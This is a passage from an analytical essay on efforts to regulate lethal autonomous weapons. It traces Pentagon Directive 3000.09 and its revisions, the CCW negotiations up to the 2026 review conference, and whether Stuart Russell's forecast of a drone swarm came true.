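The claim refers to Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed on 21 November 2012. Coronado dates it to November 2016, nine months after the date on his article. He also presents it as a response to a Human Rights Watch report, but that report came out only two days before the directive was signed. The "decade" probably comes from an administrative clause that would end the directive in November 2022 unless the department renewed it.

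Coronado writes that the policy required a human in the loop for all weapons, but the directive required only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Supervised defences such as Phalanx could go ahead under ordinary procedures if they did not target people. Most other autonomous weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This was closer to a licensing system than to a ban. The Federation of American Scientists noted that a few months before Carter signed the directive, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

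The directive did deal with the Taranis problem. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft lost contact, it was allowed to attack only targets that an operator had already selected. So it could still bomb the radar station, but it could not look for another one.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The department has revealed little about how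 it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to judge how strict the reviews have been.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum that called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of civilians and American troops. He noted that the 2023 version limits where the weapons may operate and requires that people be able to terminate an attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and if it did not, the 2023 text still applies.

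Congress may put some of these safeguards into law. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That would secure the "stop" half of Carr's link, and the Pentagon could not rewrite the law as it can a directive. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it endorses lethal autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

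Hegseth is meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. Its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unmanned weapons can still have human operators, but Russell had worried most about scalability.

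## What came of the call for a treaty, and did the forecasts hold?

No treaty on autonomous weapons followed the panel. On 21 November 2026, the members of the CCW agreed to spend two more years drafting a document and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The speakers had also forecast that the next 18 months or so would be critical, and Russell claimed that a well-funded project could build a killing swarm in about the same time.

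### What the Campaign gained

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots got press coverage, an audience of business leaders, and a statement it could quote from an arms company chairman. It already had supporters at Davos, since many members of the Forum's council on AI and robotics had signed the 2015 open letter. The campaign said that speakers on other panels that week also raised the subject of autonomous weapons.

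Carr's moral objections were the most valuable to the Campaign, because a defence minister can dismiss a campaigner's warning more easily than one from the head of a company that might build the weapons. The Campaign called his objections perhaps the most surprising of the session, and reported his warning that removing "ethics and judgement and morality" from human endeavour would take humanity somewhere "beyond our comprehension". Their value was still limited, because Carr had not clearly asked for a treaty.

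The panel deserves little credit for the diplomacy that followed. The April 2016 meeting in Geneva was already scheduled, and the review conference that December effectively was too. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), CCW members had agreed long before to consider holding one every five years.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

The April meeting was the last of three informal ones, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It produced agreed recommendations, and in December the review conference acted on them by setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member state. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, was its first chairman. The group had a mandate to discuss the weapons but not to negotiate a treaty.

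In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. These affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Most of the principles restated what states already accepted.

In 2023, the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the work, read the sentence aloud at a later briefing and called it "a carefully crafted formula" (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The wording left open whether the group was drafting a treaty, so supporters and opponents of one could each interpret it their own way.

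In den Bosch put forward a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it each session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but in March In den Bosch acknowledged that states would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

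The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Kane had advised states in 2016 not to spend too long on a definition. The states now had a working definition, which covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

The report asks states to keep the weapons under responsible human command and to limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. It also asks that they be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, a weaker version of one half of Carr's "umbilical link". These details come from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the conference documents by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

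The Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly confirmed general principles and had failed to agree on what to prohibit. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would have covered Russell's swarm, and another on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but did not reach the final text.

Treaty supporters had meanwhile opened a second route through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second resolution a year later led to consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for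 the 2023 resolution, but Kane's hope that it would "take the lead" now looked badly misplaced.

### The proposals before the Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Three plans had already been proposed.

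Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had made the most ambitious proposal, for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. It named no particular prohibitions and would have built on the elements agreed in September, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

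Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Kane had described this kind of protocol at Davos.

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

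| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American point about speed is fair, since the CCW has taken more than a decade to get this far. But a voluntary document is easy to adopt because it isn't binding, and that also makes it easy to abandon. The Pentagon's own rules illustrate the problem, since President Trump could order a rewrite of them in June 2026 with a single memorandum.

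### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters put the number at about 100. But under the consensus rule, any one of the CCW's 128 members could block a decision.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the most detailed account of what happened behind closed doors. The final document confirms that members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but does not name who objected.

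By Thursday evening, all the operative wording in the plan for a protocol by 2028 was in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A new draft on Friday afternoon used the term "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols.

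The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor to object and propose small amendments, while Russian and American delegates crowded around the Swiss chairman.

Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages. They dropped "framework" from "framework protocol", then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, and the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

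The details of Russia's objections come mainly from Løvold, who wanted a treaty and marks some of them as second-hand, including the claim that the Russian head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But the Reuters report and the change in the wording are both consistent with his account.

By then, the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than the attention it received suggested. The 2 a.m. draft still contained it but no longer committed anyone to a treaty, because "instrument" can mean either a binding protocol or a set of recommendations. Treaty supporters had made their biggest concession when they gave up the word "protocol". Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" also weakened the draft, since that phrase at least indicated what the document should contain.

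Under the adopted mandate, the experts will set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, consider whether those laws need developing, and recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and report to the members in 2028.

### Was the outcome progress?

Izumi Nakamitsu, who holds Kane's old post as the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She also conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Tired negotiators insisted that the deal was better than nothing and that it showed UN disarmament talks could still work, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

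This view has some merit. The experts have now been asked for the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate required only elements of one. They also have two years instead of three, and a date has been set for the question of legal force.

The critics were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark, whose institute had helped with the 2015 open letter, said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

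The critics have the better argument on their main concern. The experts must adopt their report by consensus, so any state that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028. Nothing in the mandate makes Russia or the United States more likely to agree by then. The experts will therefore most likely produce a non-binding document, if they produce one at all.

Some campaigners want to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Japan argued for staying in the CCW because rules will work only if the countries with advanced technology take part. Several European states have also recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined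 it. This suggests that states might also abandon a ban on autonomous weapons if an enemy still had them.

A protocol inside the CCW would also bind only the states that accepted it, so consensus does not solve the problem of states staying out. The major powers might accept rules they helped to write, but consensus lets them decide how weak those rules are.

### Were the next 18 months critical?

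The accounts differ on whether Russell or Kane made the diplomatic forecast and on what it meant. In the Campaign's version, governments had 18 months to two years to start negotiations. In TechNewsWorld's, the matter was urgent instead because some people would use the technology irresponsibly or even maliciously. Both speakers may have said something similar.

The period, counted from the panel, ended between July 2017 and January 2018. Governments created the expert group in that time but cancelled its first session, planned for August 2017, for lack of money. The group met only that November. No negotiations began in that period, and none had begun by the end of the 2026 conference.

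That record fits the warning, since states let the period pass and have not had another chance. It also fits the gloomier view that they never had one. The same consensus rule applied in 2016, so a binding protocol would have needed the consent of Israel and the United States, and both had already said they wanted to keep the option of autonomous weapons open. The strongest argument for Russell's or Kane's version of the warning is that the weapons were mostly plans then, and governments give up plans more easily than weapons their soldiers are using.

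### Could anyone have built the swarm?

Russell's estimate of 18 to 24 months assumed funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or well over $20 billion in 2016 prices. DARPA's entire 2016 budget was about $3 billion. Nobody is known to have spent Manhattan Project sums on a swarm for killing people, so the absence of such a swarm in January 2018 does not prove him wrong.

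Most people encountered the scenario through *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make. The Future of Life Institute released it in November 2017, the week the expert group first met. Palm-sized drones with cameras, face recognition and a small explosive charge hunt down politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film combines and miniaturizes existing technologies, and that time to prevent such a future is running out. The film left out the condition about funding, which made it more alarming than what he had said at Davos.

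The war in Ukraine has since shown that a country at war can build a million armed aircraft, a number that sounded extreme in 2016, in less than a year. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, many of them small, cheap and armed. But most of those drones needed a pilot, and Russell's argument about scalability depended on a swarm that didn't.

It is much less certain how far the pilots have disappeared. Many drones in Ukraine can finish an attack by themselves once an operator has locked them on to a target, so jamming in the last few hundred metres does not stop them. The experts' 2026 definition would probably exclude these drones, because a person still chooses the target and when to attack it. It would include a drone that flies into an area and looks for somebody to attack.

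UN investigators wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone while operating that way. In October 2026 Løvold pointed to newspaper reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. A month later activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places, but not widely. Campaigners have reason to make the problem sound large, so their statement that use was limited is fairly convincing.

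Other statements are weaker evidence than they sound. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told governments in June 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were now a reality, according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. His figure of more than 1,000 civilians killed in Sudan between January and May covers all drone strikes, and most drones have pilots. Reuters reports the use of "AI-assisted" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but that phrase can include software that only suggests a target to an officer.

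In August, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They evidently thought this had not yet happened, or at least that nobody had proved it.

It is hard to prove that a drone chose its own target, because the wreckage looks much the same as if a person had chosen it, and investigators would need the drone's software or records to tell. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their drones can do, and armies may prefer to hide it. Some autonomous attacks on people have probably taken place, but their number is unknown. Nothing like Russell's swarm has been confirmed.

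This suggests that 18 to 24 months was optimistic. Russia and Ukraine have had nearly five years of full-scale war, huge drone budgets and a strong reason to replace human pilots, since jamming can cut them off from their drones. But their problem is harder than the one Russell's attacker would face. They need drones that can find soldiers and vehicles despite camouflage and electronic interference, whereas his attacker could send cheap machines against unprotected people and accept that most would miss. A rich state could perhaps have built that cruder swarm by 2018. A swarm that picked out men of a certain age was probably beyond the image recognition of 2016 at any budget, but it is much more plausible for a project that starts now.
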